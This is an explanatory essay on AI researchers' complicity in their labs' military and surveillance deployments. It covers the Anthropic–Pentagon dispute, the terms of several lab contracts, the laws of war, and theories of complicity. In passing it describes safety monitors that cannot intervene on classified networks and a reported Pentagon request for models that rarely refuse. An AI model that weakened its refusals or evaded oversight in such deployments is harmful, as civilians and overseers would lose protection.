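# When researchers become complicit in their lab's harmful deployments

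## What is complicity, and what have AI labs sold to armies and police?

Complicity means contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. The question arises for people at AI labs because their employers sell software with so many uses. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each build general-purpose models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write, program and analyse documents. Each company has sold its models to the US military as well as to the public. A few researchers have resigned over such sales, and many more have stayed.

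A researcher usually faces the question of complicity through ordinary work. She might, for example, make a model follow long instructions more reliably. Her improvement goes into the next model, which goes to everybody, including students, insurers, hospital administrators, and intelligence analysts who look for targets. She may think some of those uses are wrong, but she cannot see them, nobody is likely to tell her about them, and her daily work looks the same whether or not they happen. Her share of responsibility depends partly on moral theory and partly on facts about contracts and computer systems.

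### The basic terms

Suppose a man breaks into a neighbour's house. He is the principal, the person who commits the wrong itself. His cousin, who knew the plan and lent him a ladder, is a contributor, and complicit in the burglary. A friend who climbs in with him and carries out the television is more than complicit. He is a co-principal, because the two commit the wrong jointly. The burglar's tennis partner, who didn't know about the plan or help with it, is only an associate, though the neighbours may think less of him for the company he keeps.

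The assistant who sold the ladder is also a contributor, because the word covers anyone whose act helps, or could help, the principal commit the wrong. Her case is harder because philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much she must have known or wanted to deserve any blame.

Complicity also requires a wrong. If the man owned the house and had lost his keys, the cousin who lent him the ladder was not complicit in anything. Likewise, a researcher whose model helps an army do something justified is not complicit, so a military contract alone does not prove complicity.

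Sharing an employer does not make someone complicit either. A Google scientist whose software never reaches a military customer associates with the company's defence business, while a colleague who trains Gemini, which Google sells to the Pentagon, contributes to it. The chain from the researcher to the harm is longer than in the burglary example, however. If a commander uses a model in an unlawful strike, the commander is the principal, the company contributes by supplying the model, and the researcher contributes by helping to build it. An engineer who sat with the targeting staff and helped to pick the target would come much closer to being a co-principal.

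### From a training run to a command post

A lawsuit has made one route from research to military use unusually public. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, sued the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the "Department of War" since September 2025. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the route in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying largely on facts that neither side disputed.

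Anthropic teaches Claude what to refuse during training. The commercial version is also protected by filters that monitor for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and by a usage policy that customers accept. Customers reach the model through Anthropic's own service or through a partner such as a cloud company. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through partner platforms.

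When Anthropic's model is deployed on a classified network, the company hands it to the Pentagon or a main contractor, and its part in the deployment largely ends there. Such a network is a government computer system closed to outsiders, including the company that supplied the model. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test the model on prompts that imitate real work before they approve it, and the model does not change after that. Anthropic cannot read users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The company therefore, in Lin's words, "is incapable of enforcing" its usage policy by technical means.

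The end user is an analyst or a commander. The Pentagon used Claude inside Maven, a system supplied by Palantir, to analyse intelligence data, according to the BBC report in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's finding that US Central Command also used Claude in the bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification". When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of that war, he did not know. This shows how little even the head of a company can know about how its tools are used, and a researcher several levels below him will ordinarily know less. His answer is not evidence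 that Claude played a part in the strike.

Much military use of AI is duller than this. The Pentagon also runs GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work. One official complained to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the platform could not build agents or work inside an email inbox. Another official told staff not to bring in any product they had not put through AI at least once. A researcher who pictures only air strikes or only paperwork will misjudge what most of her users are doing.

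### The contracts, 2018 to 2026

Google was the first of these companies to set itself public limits. In June 2018, after employees protested against its work on Maven, it published a set of AI principles. It promised not to pursue surveillance that broke international norms, or technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or to help directly in injuring them. OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024, and Google removed both of its promises in February 2025. Google's promise about injury already had a gap. Injuring people is not the principal purpose of a general-purpose model, so Google could arguably have sold one to an army without breaking the promise.

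Anthropic was early to military work, despite its later reputation as the company that refused. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, wrote in April 2026 that the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations" (text in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). Anthropic's policy for military users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic calls those two prohibitions its red lines, a term that usually means uses a company says it won't support under any circumstances. But according to a Pentagon official's declaration, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic said in December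 2025 that the Pentagon could call it in real time to ask for an exception.

In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork through a freedom of information lawsuit. The pages show that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". They could receive briefings on military missions and threats to guide their development work, and in return they would advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and join it in simulated exercises. This role goes well beyond selling software. Whether it makes the companies' contribution worse depends on what the Pentagon does next, but it weakens the defence that they sold a neutral product without knowing its purpose.

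The dispute over limits began that autumn. The Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to accept an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a model for whatever the law allows. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to write the clause into all of the department's contracts for AI services.

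Amodei set out Anthropic's reasons in emails, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later quoted. Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. It also argued that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". Neither argument opposed war itself, and Amodei stated publicly that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. Because the limit on autonomous weapons rests on present reliability, it could change as the models improve, which matters to a researcher who opposes such weapons on principle.

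Hegseth argued that lawful military decisions belong to the elected government and its commanders, and that a supplier should not be able to veto them. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to address sabotage by adversaries, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

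OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the deal hours after publicly backing Anthropic's stand. Many AI researchers and policy experts criticised the deal, and Altman later called it "definitely rushed". OpenAI published several clauses on 28 February in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added stricter wording on surveillance on 2 March. Sources told Axios a day later that nobody had yet formally signed the new wording (*Scoop*, 2026). The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had released only snippets, so outsiders had to take the company's account on trust.

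The March wording came with an assurance that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. At the time, OpenAI also held a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, according to federal procurement data reported in Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. On its face, the contract is compatible with the assurance, because Cyber Command is a military command and not an intelligence agency. But an employee who thought the published agreement was OpenAI's only military business would have been mistaken.

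Google signed an agreement in April 2026 to put its AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with such agreements, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, but not Anthropic. By September, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were both running in Maven.

There is less public evidence of sales to police. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the federal government's central purchasing agency to offer Claude Gov to all three branches. When the ban came, leaders of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the immigration police, ordered firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools for the whole department. The order suggests that some staff had been able to reach the tools, but it doesn't show what anyone did with them. OpenAI's military contract excludes domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers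 as police, and other laws permit it, so the contract sets no stricter limit than existing law.

### What the terms bind

Anthropic's usage policy and OpenAI's agreement, the two sets of terms with the most public detail, differ more in how they pursue their aims than in the aims themselves.

| | Anthropic's policy for military users | OpenAI's agreement, with the March wording |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Any use outside a short list of prohibitions | "All lawful purposes" |
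| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from brokers |
| Control of safety filters | Anthropic before delivery, and not afterwards | OpenAI, throughout |
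| Means of noticing a breach | None of its own on classified networks | Automatic classifiers and OpenAI staff with security clearance |

Anthropic's prohibitions are firmer than OpenAI's because they apply whatever the law permits. OpenAI's restriction on weapons applies only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so loosening them later would not loosen the restriction. But the published text dates only one directive, in a sentence about testing, and the sentence that restricts weapons has no date. OpenAI's better argument is technical. A fully autonomous weapon would need a copy of the model on board, and OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud. This is convincing for a drone that has lost its data link, but less so for one that still has it.

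The surveillance wording depends on the word "intentionally". An analyst who collects Americans' messages while following a foreigner has not deliberately tracked an American, and this is close to the case that worried Amodei. But the March revision closed a gap by covering data that the government buys, since it can buy records that it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain.

OpenAI's terms are stronger on detecting misuse, at least on paper. OpenAI complained that other laboratories had relied mainly on usage policies in national security work, and Lin's findings about Claude Gov support this complaint. OpenAI controls its own filters, can update them, and can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it. Outsiders cannot check how well any of this works. In the version of the contract that The Intercept obtained, the government blacked out the whole section on "System Oversight". The contract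 also provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the armed forces, in "warfighting support settings" that include combatant commands. These engineers could notice misuse that nobody at Anthropic could have seen, but they would also be much closer to the misuse itself.

The text of Google's classified agreement is not public. According to press accounts from April, it permits any lawful government use. It also states that the government "should not" use the system to watch its own population en masse, or to run autonomous weapons that humans do not properly supervise. "Should not" expresses an expectation, and Google probably could not enforce it as a prohibition. Google must also reportedly help adjust its safety filters when the government asks, and it cannot veto lawful operations. If these accounts are accurate, Google's terms are the weakest of the three on both prohibited uses and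 control of the safety filters.

Filters matter especially to researchers because safety teams help decide what a model refuses. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (September 2026) described a contract document that defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI's spokesperson said that the document was an early draft, that the company had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also says no active contract contains the phrase.

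Their account may well be right, but the records are unclear. The Intercept had asked for final documents only, and nothing it received was marked "draft". A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said that it was not the final text. A separate document shows that OpenAI agreed to some version of the amendment on 6 February. The 27 February agreement still has the heading about mission models, but everything beneath it is blacked out. The Pentagon asked for a model that seldom refuses, OpenAI denies having promised one, and an employee without access to the signed contract cannot tell whether it did.

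### Where the Anthropic case stands

The government issued its designation under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August 2026, Judge Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had no evidence that the company would sabotage its models. She added that the Pentagon remains free to choose another supplier.

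The D.C. Circuit, however, upheld the parallel designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence to think Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's litigation record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it.

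The Pentagon began replacing Claude without waiting for the courts to rule. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters in September that about 90% of classified work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the military had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reason to play down any difficulty in the change.

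Anthropic's ties to national security work continued after the ban. In April 2026, a month after the designation, the company was discussing its new Mythos model with senior White House officials. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy the model, according to news reports from about that time cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

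## When is a military or surveillance use wrong in the first place?

Two engineers at the same laboratory can agree about what makes someone complicit and still disagree about whether their employer did wrong. Suppose both accept that training a model makes them contributors to whatever the Pentagon does with it, and believe that their model helped to find targets in Iran. One thinks the war was a justified response to a threat, so she believes she helped with something legitimate. The other thinks it was aggression, so he believes he helped to kill people nobody had a right to attack. Working out how much of the model each of them built would not settle their disagreement, which is about whether the war was justified.

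Most public arguments about military AI start from one of four positions: refusing all military work, supporting defence but ruling out some uses, deferring to elected governments, or accepting a duty to help a democracy defend itself.

### Four positions on military work

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, urge AI researchers to refuse military funding and partners. They believe that killing a human being is a "profound, unrepairable harm". They include basic research in this refusal, partly because a 2024 analysis of Pentagon grant calls by Widder and colleagues found that even programmes labelled "basic" tended to favour proposals that served military aims, and that some set out to train students for the defence workforce. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia call AI researchers "implicated", a term they take from the scholar Michael Rothberg. It is wider than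 complicity because it covers people who contribute to a harmful system, or merely benefit from it, without controlling it, and it does not assign blame. A researcher whose salary rises because armies want AI is implicated even if her own work never reaches an army.

Someone who believes that killing always does irreparable harm might still kill to prevent more killing, so a complete refusal to do weapons research needs a further argument. Forge, in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007), offers one that does not depend on pacifism. Weapons researchers produce designs, which outlast the emergencies that justified them. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed his rifle in 1946 to protect the Soviet Union, and lived to see Al Qaeda use it in Iraq. Working only on precise weapons does not solve the problem, because a commander will prefer a guided bomb whether the aim is to hit a bridge and spare the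 hospital beside it or to hit the hospital. Forge still permits weapons research when a country faces an immediate threat of aggression.

Forge's argument only partly fits language models. In his view, nobody may knowingly supply other people with a way of doing harm if there is no justification for the harm itself. People in a weapons laboratory know what they are providing, because weapons are made to kill and destroy. A general-purpose model has many other uses, which weakens the comparison. But his worry about losing control applies well. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model on a classified network, and training methods, like rifle designs, outlast the product they were first developed for.

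Anthropic's chief executive supports defence work but refuses particular uses. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) calls the partly autonomous weapons now used in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" and says fully autonomous ones may prove critical too. This position makes most sense if the reason for helping an army also limits the help. If an army deserves support because it protects a free society, helping the government watch that whole society defeats the purpose. The weakness of such refusals is that they rule out kinds of use rather than particular wars. If a researcher thinks her country has started an unjust war, she will find that they still permit most of the fighting.

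Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, would leave such choices to the government. Angelo (2026) reports in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* that Luckey thinks a defence company that sets limits beyond the law is choosing "corporatocracy" over democracy. Sam Altman also thinks elected governments should outrank companies, but he promised that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because it would violate the Constitution, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026).

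Estlund's *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007) makes a more careful case for deference than either businessman does. Estlund imagines a jailer who knows that a jury has convicted an innocent man after a fair trial. He thinks the jailer should not let the man escape, because the court made an honest and competent attempt to settle his guilt and the jailer has no right to substitute his own verdict. Similarly, he thinks soldiers should still fight if their democracy seriously considered whether a war was just and got the answer wrong. Estlund calls this the honest mistake standard. It does not excuse soldiers whose government never seriously considered the question. Severe limits on public debate, official deception, or a political system tilted towards those eager for war would each be a reason to doubt that it had, and he thinks that declarations of war have often lacked the authority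 he describes. Anyone who defers on Estlund's terms must therefore examine how the government reached its decision, which Luckey's version does not require.

The comparison between a court and a war is also imperfect. The convict lives under the court that misjudged him, but the people a foreign army bombs never belonged to the democracy that made the mistake, and it is hard to see why they should suffer for it. Estlund also mainly objects to people who thwart a legitimate decision. He accepts that a jailer may resign with due notice, though he doubts that the jailer may walk out at once to avoid a particular order. A researcher who leaves a laboratory does not stop the government from buying a model elsewhere. By contrast, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia suggest that researchers who cannot avoid military funding look for ways to sabotage military agendas collectively, and Estlund's argument,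 where its conditions hold, counts directly against that.

The fourth position makes helping a duty. Its best-known defenders are Alex Karp, the chief executive of Maven's supplier, Palantir, and Nicholas Zamiska, the company's head of corporate affairs. In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary of their book on X, which drew 32 million views, according to Fortune (2026). In *The Technological Republic, in brief*, Karp and Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley owes a debt to the country that made its rise possible, and that its engineers have an "affirmative obligation" to take part in national defence. Their most persuasive point is about fairness to soldiers, who may die if skilled engineers refuse to help on moral grounds. If a Marine asks for a better rifle, they write, the country should build it, and it should do the same with software, even while people argue about whether the Marine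 should be abroad at all.

Palantir profits when people accept this argument. That does not make the argument wrong, but it proves less than Karp and Zamiska want. A duty to contribute to defence does not require engineers to build whatever the armed forces request. They could meet it by securing hospital networks against foreign hackers. Supporting the soldier is also harder to separate from supporting the war when the product is targeting software. Body armour protects a Marine whether or not the war is just. Software that produces target lists faster may protect her too, but it also lets her side attack more people.

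### Three military uses and the laws of war

Researchers who don't refuse all military work have to judge the particular use. Philosophers of war ask separately whether a country is right to fight and whether it fights in the right way. The laws of war impose three main duties on how it fights. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to target only combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military gain. Precaution requires attackers to do what they feasibly can to check the target and spare civilians, for example by waiting until a street is empty. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* explains that these duties call for judgement about a particular situation. There is no fixed number of deaths that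 counts as excessive. An army can also fulfil all three duties while fighting a war that its country was wrong to start.

**Missile defence** passes these tests most easily, because an incoming missile is plainly a military target. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, says that armies generally use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always under a human operator who can intervene. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that countries have had automatic air defences since at least the 1980s, because several missiles can arrive faster than a crew can react. These systems still make mistakes,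 such as the American Patriot system's friendly-fire incidents in 2003, so precaution includes checking for other aircraft.

Even a defensive weapon could be used in an unjust war. Forge recalls that when Ronald Reagan proposed a missile shield in 1983, the Soviet Union apparently saw it as part of an offensive strategy, in which America could strike first and then use the shield to stop any surviving Soviet missiles. A researcher who works on missile defence has a good answer to concerns about civilians, but she still needs to judge the government that would control the shield.

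**AI-assisted targeting** is harder to judge. A model sifts intelligence and proposes targets, and a person approves or rejects them. Used patiently, such a system could help an army avoid harming civilians, because it can compare far more images and reports than a human staff can and might detect that a former barracks is now a clinic. Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, which more than 130 organisations and some employees of Google and OpenAI signed in 2026, argues that armies use these systems for speed instead, and that speed reduces human review to a formality. It cites reports that the United States and Israel struck nearly 2,000 targets in Iran within 48 hours.

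That is about one target every 86 seconds. The figure is alarming, but it doesn't show that nobody checked. Planners may have prepared many of the targets long before, many reviewers can work at once, and according to the statement, much remains unclear about AI's precise role. It would be more useful to know how long a reviewer spends on each target, what she sees besides the model's recommendation, and how often she rejects one. If she has twenty seconds and almost never rejects a target, the army is not taking serious precautions.

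There are technical reasons to want real human review. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model trained on forest scenes may misidentify vehicles in a desert, that commanders may defer to faulty advice, and that operators often cannot inspect why a model produced its output. The joint statement also quotes Amodei's argument about reliability, which is awkward for Anthropic. If a model cannot safely choose targets alone, an officer who approves its list without checking adds very little safety. The company's red line on autonomous weapons therefore protects civilians only where human review is real, and Anthropic cannot check whether it is on classified networks.

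**Weapons that select their own targets** remove that review altogether. The ICRC defines them as weapons that a person activates and whose sensors then trigger a strike when something fits a general profile, such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle. A landmine meets this definition, so the weapon need not contain any AI. The ICRC (2026) explains that the legal difficulty is that a commander has to judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, throughout the area and for as long as it stays active. This may be manageable for a weapon used against warships in a small patch of open sea for ten minutes, but it is much harder for one used against people in a town for a week. A soldier gains protection the moment he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, which can happen after the commander has made her judgement.

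For this reason, and on ethical grounds, the ICRC (2022) wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. Better sensors would address Amodei's complaint about reliability, but they would not fully address the ICRC's objection, because it holds that humans must make the legal judgement. Scharre also thinks that humans must keep control of warfare, but he considers a total ban unrealistic because armies fear reacting more slowly than their enemies. It is also easy to move from assistance to autonomy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that some loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find something to hit, can switch between human approval and automatic attack depending on the mission.

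Governments have not agreed on a treaty to settle the matter, and a United Nations arms conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without launching negotiations on one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to Russian and American opposition. The general laws of war still apply, but a contract that permits every lawful use does not impose the stricter limits the ICRC wants.

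### Surveillance that is lawful but wrong

The laws of war usually don't cover surveillance at home, and domestic law can leave large gaps. Amodei gives the example of commercial data, such as records of people's movements, web browsing and associations, which agencies can buy without a warrant. He argues that AI can now assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale.

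Suppose an agency buys a file of phone locations and gives it to an AI model. One phone is at the same address every night, so the model can infer its owner's probable name. The phone is also at a mosque on Sundays, and it was at a cancer clinic one Tuesday and a protest in June. The model adds browsing records, writes a page about the owner, and then does the same for everyone else in the city. The agency may have broken no law at any step. A team of analysts used to need days to compile one such profile, so the agency had to choose whom to investigate. Because no agency had enough analysts to profile everyone, the law did not need to forbid it.

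Mass surveillance is wrong because of what the government can do with all the data combined. It learns things it might otherwise need a warrant to find out, about people it does not suspect of anything. These people cannot correct errors in profiles they have never seen. An official could use the profiles to embarrass a rival or list everyone at a protest, and people who fear this may stay at home. Advertisers can buy much of the same data, but they cannot arrest or deport anyone. These objections are all weaker when police get a warrant and use a model to search one kidnapping suspect's records, so a researcher has little reason to treat all surveillance alike.

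The strongest reason for refusing a lawful use is that the legislature has not decided to allow it. A defender of deference would reply that Congress can ban these purchases, which members of both parties already oppose, and that a company should not legislate through its contracts. Under Estlund's standard, a legislature that had openly debated mass profiling and approved it would have some claim to deference, but one that has simply not updated its laws has made no decision to defer to. A researcher can refuse on this ground without thinking herself wiser than the voters.

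Amodei objects only to domestic surveillance. This distinction has a basis, because a government that watches its own citizens can escape their control. But people in other countries also have an interest in keeping their illnesses and friendships private. A researcher who objects to mass profiling because it harms the people profiled will find Anthropic's red line too narrow.

### What AI professionals think of defence work

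The evidence on professional opinion is old. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey of 160 AI professionals in American industry by researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Both halves of the title come from survey answers. About 38% of respondents felt positive about working on AI projects with Pentagon funding, nearly 40% were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative. Respondents said the most compelling reasons to take part were interesting research and the chance to do good.

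CSET ran the survey before the large AI laboratories sold language models to the Pentagon, and the result concerns Pentagon projects in general. Someone neutral about such projects might have welcomed logistics work and refused targeting work. In a more recent protest, more than 560 Google employees signed a letter against classified military work in April 2026, but the number of signatures does not show what their colleagues think.

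Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a newer Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults, conducted in spring 2025, in which 48% opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. Support rose to 53% when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was developing them. For at least some respondents, whether it is right to build a weapon depends on what an adversary is doing. The survey doesn't show whether the people who train the models would answer the same way.

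## What makes a contributor complicit, and to what degree?

An army uses a laboratory's model to help choose targets, and one of the strikes that follow breaks the laws of war and kills civilians. A researcher at the laboratory worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text. She dislikes the military contract, told her manager so when the company signed it, and kept working. Philosophers who agree that the strike was wrong can still disagree about whether she is complicit in it. They differ mainly over whether complicity requires her to have made a difference to the strike, and over how much it counts in her favor that she never wanted it.

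### Making a difference and taking part

We usually hold people responsible for the difference their own acts make. This standard works well when one person acts alone but badly when many people cause a harm together. Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, imagines three people who stab a man to death, when any two of the wounds would have killed him. Each attacker can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, so if people were responsible only for the difference they made, nobody would be responsible for his death. Similarly, each of the hundreds of researchers who work on a model can truthfully say that it would have been nearly as good without them.

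In *Complicitous Accountability*, the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz (2000) argues that anyone who intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for it in some form. Under his principle, which Lawson quotes, people are accountable for what they do together "independently of the actual difference I make". His main case is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. About 8,000 airmen took part, and the city would still have burned if any one of them had stayed at home. Kutz holds each of them accountable for the firestorm, even if he didn't want the city to burn, because each set out to do his part of the raid.

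Kutz also considers a company that sells land mines for wars in poor countries. Its vice-president for sales, an engineer and a shipping clerk all take part. The engineer is difficult to judge because whether he shares the company's goal depends on how he thinks of his job. He shares it if he thinks he is making control modules, or whatever the company sells, but not if he thinks he is supplying foreign wars, and he need not intend any sale. Kutz still counts him as a participant, but a less accountable one than the vice-president, who cannot do her job without promoting the mines' destructiveness or reliability.

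The pretraining researcher's dislike of the contract therefore doesn't clear her. But an AI laboratory, unlike the mine company, has many businesses. She can reply that her project is the general model, and that the military contract is a separate project run by others at the company. That reply would fail if she had trained a version only for national security customers. Since she trained a model that serves everybody, Kutz's verdict depends on how one describes her work, and people tend to describe their own work in ways that favor them.

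Lawson avoids this problem by replacing intention with knowledge. In his version, a person is accountable if she knowingly contributes to a harm that many people cause together, whether or not she thinks of herself as part of a group. The researcher would be accountable once she knew what the army was doing with the model. But Lawson designed his version to cover motorists who contribute to climate change, so it would make almost everyone in a rich country accountable for a terrible harm.

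Critics of Kutz also object that his principle makes all participants equally guilty, so that each airman answers for the whole of Dresden and the shipping clerk for every mine. Lawson replies that some jobs make people treat the harmful result as a goal more than others do. This is a useful test for AI companies. An engineer who adapts a model for targeting staff succeeds when the staff get more targets out of it, whereas a pretraining researcher succeeds when the model predicts text better, and she could do her job perfectly even if no army ever used it.

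Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that a person is complicit only if they affect what the principal does. Someone who pays a hitman causes a death through the hitman, but only the hitman is the killer. Someone who lends a burglar tools is complicit if the burglar uses them, even if the burglar could have got in without them. If the burglar leaves them in his van and they play no part in the burglary, the lender has only tried to help. Gardner thinks a failed attempt to help may still be wrong, but he doesn't count it as complicity.

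After the attacks of September 2001, US government lawyers wrote memoranda that gave legal cover for the abuse of prisoners. In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz (2007) argues that many of the abuses would probably have happened even if the lawyers had refused, and that some may have happened before the lawyers wrote anything. He sees little basis for saying that the lawyers caused the abuses, but he still considers the lawyers complicit. In his view, it is enough that a person's help could have made a difference, like a spare set of tools that a burglar carries in case the first set breaks.

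Gardner, like Kutz, does not excuse the researcher simply because the army could have bought another company's model. He accepts that help can be real even when the wrongdoer did not need it. They disagree about help that goes unused. If an engineer builds a feature that ranks buildings by military value, and the officers who plan the unlawful strike never switch it on, Gardner would not call the engineer complicit in that strike, but Kutz might.

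Nobody can switch off pretraining as they could an optional feature. Training sets the model's parameters together, and every answer depends on them. So even by Gardner's standard, the researcher has probably contributed to the strike. But nobody could say how much, or show that a slightly worse model would have picked a different building.

Gardner is stricter than Kutz about causation, but he thinks that failing to prevent a wrong can sometimes make someone an accomplice. People usually do better to look after their own conduct, because they can control it more easily than anyone else's. But an employee with security clearance who sees from a system's records that a customer is breaking the law is unusually well placed to act. If she says nothing, she could be complicit by Gardner's reasoning, even though she built nothing that the customer used.

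### What the contributor intends

Catholic moral theologians developed another way of judging people who help with wrongdoing, which *Further Clarity on Co-operation and Morality* (Oderberg, 2017) defends without relying on religious premises. In this tradition, cooperation is formal if a person helps because she wants the wrong to happen, and formal cooperation is always wrong. Cooperation is material if she doesn't want the wrong to happen but helps for another reason, such as fear or money. The researcher who dislikes the contract is a material cooperator.

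Material cooperation can still be wrong. Oderberg holds that no one may carry out any part of the wrongful act, however reluctantly. A person who only supplies the means may do so on three conditions. Her act must be innocent in itself, like holding a ladder. She must not benefit from the wrong. Her reason must also be good enough, and it must be stronger if the wrong is grave, if her help is close to the wrongful act, or if the wrongdoer could not easily manage without her.

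Training a language model is innocent in itself. The researcher's salary probably meets the condition about benefits too, if the company would pay her the same without the army's money. In Oderberg's example, a man fails this condition because he pays for a people-trafficking boat and expects to get double his money back from the proceeds. A bonus that depended on how many targets the army struck with the model would also fail it.

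Oderberg measures closeness mainly in causal steps. A man who sets up a roadblock weeks before a terrorist plants a bomb is still close to the bombing if the plan needs almost nothing else. Closeness is also relative. Handing a surgeon an instrument is closer to the operation than giving the anaesthetic, which is closer than bringing the patient's last meal. The pretraining researcher is several steps from the strike, because colleagues adapt her model, a contractor installs it, an analyst queries it, and an officer decides what to do with the answer. An engineer who changes the filters on the military version is much closer.

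She also needs a better reason to help if the war's aims are worse. Oderberg thinks a pacifist who refuses even to type letters of condolence to soldiers' families takes the idea of cooperation too far. If a country is fighting to recover territory that a neighbour invaded, he thinks avoiding a loss of wages is reason enough to give remote help. If it is fighting to enslave or exterminate its neighbours, wages may not be enough. A researcher who could find another well-paid job within a month has less to lose than most workers, so her salary gives her a weaker reason to continue.

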